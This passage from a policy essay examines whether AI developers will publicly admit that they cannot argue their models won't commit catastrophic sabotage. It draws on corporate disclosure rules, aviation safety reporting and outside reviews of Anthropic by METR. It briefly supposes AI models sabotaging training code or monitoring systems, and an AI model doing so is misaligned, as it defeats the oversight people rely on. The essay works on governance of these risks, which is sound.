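American companies have faced a similar choice for two decades. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires managers of public companies to say each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. They must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a significant error in the accounts.

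Reporting a material weakness is quite close to a declaration of inability. The company is saying that it can't rely on its controls to make sure its accounts are right, though the accounts may still be correct.

Sarah Rice and David Weber, in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), studied companies that later had to correct accounting errors linked to weak controls. All of them should have reported a weakness at the time, but only about a third did, and that share fell over the years. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report, as we would expect if managers feared investors' reaction.

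So even with a legal duty and a fairly precise definition, silence was weak evidence of good controls. Suppose 10% of companies have a material weakness and a third of those admit it. About 6.9% of the companies that report nothing still have one, so a company's silence should only slightly lower an investor's estimate of the chance that it has a weakness.

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu again looked at companies that had corrected their accounts. They found no sign that companies were penalized more if they had failed to report a weakness in their controls. Class-action lawsuits and the replacement of managers and auditors were all more likely at companies that *had* reported one. A plausible reason is that managers who have admitted to weak controls can't easily claim that the errors surprised them.

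This finding weakens the hope that developers will declare out of fear of the consequences of silence. But it is not conclusive, because the companies that reported may have had worse weaknesses, and so deserved worse treatment. The sample also leaves out every company that admitted a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct its accounts, and those companies are the most likely to have benefited from honesty.

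The comparison with AI is imperfect in other ways. Accountants know how to repair most weak controls, so admitting a weakness usually leads to a fix, whereas a developer might have to say that no known method would help. Accounting errors also tend to be discovered eventually, which is how the researchers identified the companies that had kept quiet. A developer whose safety argument is weak but whose model happens to be harmless may never be found out. For this reason, the accounting evidence probably makes the incentive to admit a problem look stronger than it would be for AI developers.

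### Reasons to declare anyway

Candour does bring some rewards. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports at first, but changed his mind because the August one contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He came away thinking somewhat better of Anthropic, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. But he reads documents of nearly 200 pages for a living, and customers are more likely to see the headline.

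A declaration could help more with recruitment. A company's safety researchers know roughly how good its arguments are, and some will leave if it claims more than they believe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI risk on 8 September, and the company's alignment science lead publicly agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). If a company says openly what its researchers already think, they have one less reason to resign, though they may have a new one if it then does nothing about the problem.

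Developers might also gain influence over the law. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he describes a "race to the top" in which a responsible company raises the standard for everyone, but adds that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. By that logic, Anthropic should avoid any announcement that would make it lose its position, even one that might lead to better laws.

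The most concrete benefit of the declaration is protection against a later charge of concealment. Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks from the public and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A developer that had published its doubts about a model could answer such a charge with a dated document. But the same document would help a plaintiff argue that the developer had knowingly exposed the public to danger.

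How much a declaration would hurt a developer in court depends on what the developer did next. If it took the model out of use, it could show that it had acted on what it knew, but if it carried on, it would have given plaintiffs proof that it knew about the problem and did not stop. OpenAI seems to have seen the value of stopping. When Florida asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesperson responded that the company had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Anthropic's current policy allows it to admit the problem and keep going, which is the course with the greatest legal risk.

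A rough calculation shows how likely exposure would have to be for a company to have a financial reason to declare. Suppose declaring would cost it 5% of its value, while staying silent would cost it 20% if someone later proved it knew the standard could not be met. On financial grounds alone, it should declare only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%, since 0.25 × 20% = 5%. Even if exposure would bankrupt it, the chance would have to be above 5%. Every employee who has read the failed argument can raise that chance by resigning in public, as Coxon did, or by calling a reporter.

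## Rules that make the declaration more likely, and what they cost in credibility

A company will hardly ever declare that it cannot meet a standard if doing so forces it to stop work, but people will notice when it does. A rule that lets the company carry on as before will make it more willing to admit this, but everyone else can then ignore the admission more easily.

### How much should a declaration cost?

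Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because none of their possible conclusions automatically stops the company. He thinks the reports can still constrain what the company does. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on its protections against weapons misuse. When staff later discussed changing the filters, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged risky changes without ruling any out. He also expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, though he says the resulting pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

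Williams and Freund think dropping the pause gave up a valuable signal, because they expect a pause to be more credible than a report that admits unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment. They add that, under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate protections would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators.

They still favour the change on balance. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the commitment and explain why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it was giving up less than other critics believed.

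A signal that no company will ever send is worth nothing, however convincing it would be. To see how this affects the choice of penalty, let *c* be the cost of declaring, from 0 if nothing follows to 1 if the company must pause completely. Suppose a company that cannot make its case admits this with probability 1 − *c*. Others act on the admission with probability *a* + *bc*, where *a* is the chance that they act on a free admission and *b* is how much a full pause adds. The chance of getting both an admission and a response is

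(1 − *c*)(*a* + *bc*)

which is highest at *c* = (*b* − *a*)/(2*b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, the best cost is about 0.44, and the chance of an admission that leads to action is about 25%. It is 10% if declaring is free and zero if it forces a full pause.

If *b* is smaller than *a*, the best penalty is zero. So under these assumptions, a penalty is worth having only if a full pause would more than double the chance that others act. Williams and Freund probably think it would. Karnofsky, who expects most people to see a lone pause as crying wolf, probably thinks *b* is tiny or even negative. Real behaviour won't be linear, and the formula leaves out any direct benefit of the pause.

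The type of consequence a company faces for declaring matters too, since it makes the declaration more believable only if it deters companies with nothing to admit more than those with a real problem. A pause probably does this. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to stop its main business to get it, while one that was afraid of its own model might have stopped anyway. The risk of a lawsuit works less well because it deters honest companies at least as much as those seeking publicity.

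If a company faces no penalty for the declaration, readers have to take its word for the admission and for whatever it promises to do next. Mowshowitz calls version 3 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and says it relies on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Several possible rules would reduce the need for trust without requiring a full pause.

### An outside reviewer who gives the verdict

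If someone else can make the admission, a company doesn't have to. METR did something like this in the spring, when it found that Anthropic's chapter on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic must get such a review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, public or private. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold for "highly capable" models, so the requirement may well apply to its next Risk Report.

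The written terms are fairly good. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic doesn't require reviewers to say whether it has made the strong argument that it recommends to the industry. They have to cover whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. A reviewer could do all of this and conclude, from other evidence, that the risk is low. Most readers would remember that conclusion and forget any doubts about the argument. Anthropic could fix this by requiring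 reviewers to add one sentence stating whether it has made the argument for a named model.

The reviewer also needs to be free to publish an unwelcome answer. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment chapter, though Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers, says the companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, but adds that METR had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

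In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would also make it harder to compare companies.

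Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

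Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. The lowest tier's terms appear to fall short of section 3.6, so the tier of anyone reviewing the misalignment argument would matter.

METR has shown that a reviewer with good access will publish findings that are inconvenient for the company it reviews. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's share offering, METR said that the August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff.

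But readers couldn't check much of the reasoning. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. A declaration could be redacted in the same way, and readers might then learn that the argument fails without learning which step fails.

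Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who are relatives, romantic partners or housemates of its staff, but not friends. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

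The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. A reviewer who announces that Anthropic has failed to make its case has to wonder whether it will be invited back. Anthropic could reduce this worry with a multi-year contract that only the Trust could end, but a law giving reviewers a right of access would reduce it more.

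### Staff who disagree

Employees often know that an argument is weak before any outsider does. Anthropic already collects internal feedback on each draft Risk Report and passes it to the chief executive, the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board on these reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

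The channel for reporting breaches doesn't fit this problem very well. Anthropic recommends but does not require the strong argument about sabotage, so failing to make it is not in itself a breach. An employee would have to complain about something slightly different, such as a report that was not candid. The annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows its policy won't help much either, because it covers procedure, not whether the conclusions are right.

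California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. An employee who thinks only that the company can't show its model is safe may not be confident that there is such a danger or violation.

One remedy is a secret ballot in which everyone who worked on the safety argument says whether it met the standard. The company would have to publish the count, with a short statement from each side. A vote of 18 to 2 in favor would suggest that the company had a reasonable case, while 11 to 9 would be hard to present as a strong one. The executives would still decide what to do, so staff could vote "no" without voting to close the company.

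Employees who own shares have a reason to vote "yes", and managers can choose who works on the argument. A ballot of five people isn't very secret, and dissenters may have left before the vote. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that the industry was not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz reports this in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, along with OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers the same week. Robinson thought that culture needed more attention than specific rules. His concern applies to ballots too, because people who are afraid of their managers won't believe that a vote is anonymous.

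An outside reviewer could avoid some of these problems by interviewing staff privately. METR proposed in October that developers allow such interviews. The reviewer could then report, without naming anyone, that several of the people closest to the argument did not believe it.

### A question with a deadline

A regulator could instead ask every leading developer the same question on the same day, for example:

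*Can you make a strong argument that the most capable model in use inside your company on 1 March will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the chance of a global catastrophe?*

The developer would have to choose one of three answers:

- "Yes, and we attach the argument."
- "No."
- "We have not finished assessing this."

The regulator would publish the answers together. If a company said twice in a row that it had not finished, the regulator would record its answer as "no". This would be fair even to a company that had merely started late, because it still could not make the argument on that date.

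Fixed wording would stop companies from answering an easier question or using a vague word like "low". The common date would also make it less risky for a company to admit that it can't meet the standard. Customers may wonder whether to switch to a competitor if only one company declares inability, but they would have few alternatives if four out of five gave the same answer on the same morning.

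That gives the fifth company a strong incentive to say "yes" whether or not it is true. The regulator should therefore have outsiders examine every "yes", starting with the attached argument, and publish whether they accept it. Few people can do this work, but a "no" would need much less checking. Some companies would probably still answer falsely, as many did about their accounting controls.

The opposite failure, answering "no" by default, is also likely. Writing and defending an argument takes months, while answering "no" takes a minute. If a "no" has no consequences, every developer might give that answer every quarter, and readers would treat it as a routine disclaimer. Asking developers which step fails and what has changed since their last answer would make it harder to copy the previous response. A "no" probably also needs to put the company at some disadvantage.

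### Consequences short of a pause

The mildest real consequence is that someone more senior has to approve continuing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys models above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden. Anthropic's existing rule on board and Trust approval covers only decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, which gives the company a reason to say it relied on something else. It would be better to require approval whenever the company can't make its case, whatever reason it gives for continuing.

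The directors would decide, and the company would publish the vote and their reasons. The rule would fail if approval became a formality, which could happen because directors rely on the executives for most of their information and refusing could cost shareholders a lot of money. The Trust is in a better position because Anthropic set it up with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Still, the trustees might find it very hard to refuse for the first time after approving the last six models.

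Restricting the model's use is a bigger sacrifice and is more convincing. If a developer can't rule out sabotage of its training code, it could keep the model away from that code and still sell it for other uses, such as spreadsheet work. The declaration would name the prohibited work, and an outside reviewer could check the access logs. The restriction would also discourage false declarations, since a company with nothing to admit would be giving up useful work for no reason.

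For a leading developer, though, this restriction could be nearly as painful as a pause. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz summarises, says that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. If Anthropic had to take Claude off all of them, it would again face the sort of pressure that Karnofsky complained about. Anthropic might also hand the work to the previous model, which could have the same problem and be worse at the job, so the restriction has to cover every model for which the argument fails. A company could start with the few tasks where undetected sabotage would do the most harm, such as changing the monitoring system, and allow exceptions only if the board and the Trust approved them.

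### Protecting honest companies from punishment

Lawmakers could also make declarations less risky to make by limiting how courts and regulators can use them. American aviation has done this for individuals for half a century.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

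A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can send NASA an account of it. NASA's analysts may call the person for more details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, return the part of the form with the name on it, and share the lesson. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who sent it.

If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported the mistake within ten days of making or discovering it and had no violation in the previous five years. The mistake must also have been inadvertent and must not suggest that the person is unfit to fly. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

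NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one. The reports have led to warnings about confusing charts, badly marked runways and faulty equipment. It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became far safer over the same period, but airlines also got better engines, better training and alarms that warn crews when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some pilots file mainly to protect themselves.

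A similar system could work for engineers at AI companies. Someone who had accidentally switched off a monitor for a weekend could report it to a neutral body and help other companies avoid the same error. Anonymity would be weaker than in aviation because there are few leading developers, and colleagues might recognise the story.

The aviation system suits a company's declaration much less well. Removing the names would make the declaration useless, because readers need to know which company and model it covers. Forgiveness in the aviation system also applies to mistakes that are over, whereas a developer that keeps using a model after declaring it unproven is making a deliberate, continuing choice.

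The FAA has a separate programme for companies that report their own violations, and it requires them to stop a violation as soon as they discover it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. According to the FAA, Southwest then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before fixing the problem, and six of them turned out to have cracks. Despite the disclosure, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

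The comparison is not exact, because continuing to use an unproven model isn't necessarily illegal, but the condition is worth copying. A law could stop plaintiffs and regulators from using a declaration as evidence against the developer as long as the developer keeps the model away from the work that the failed argument covers. The developer would lose this protection if it resumed that work before an outside reviewer had accepted a new argument. Declaring would then lead to restrictions on the model, which reduce the risk, with less exposure to lawsuits, which mostly discourage honesty.

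The protection should cover only the declaration. Under the aviation rules, the FAA can still establish a violation from other evidence, and people harmed by a model should likewise be able to use emails, test records and witnesses to prove what the company knew. That would leave developers with more legal risk than they would like, but if a declaration removed all liability, a company's lawyers would recommend one for every model, including the harmless ones.
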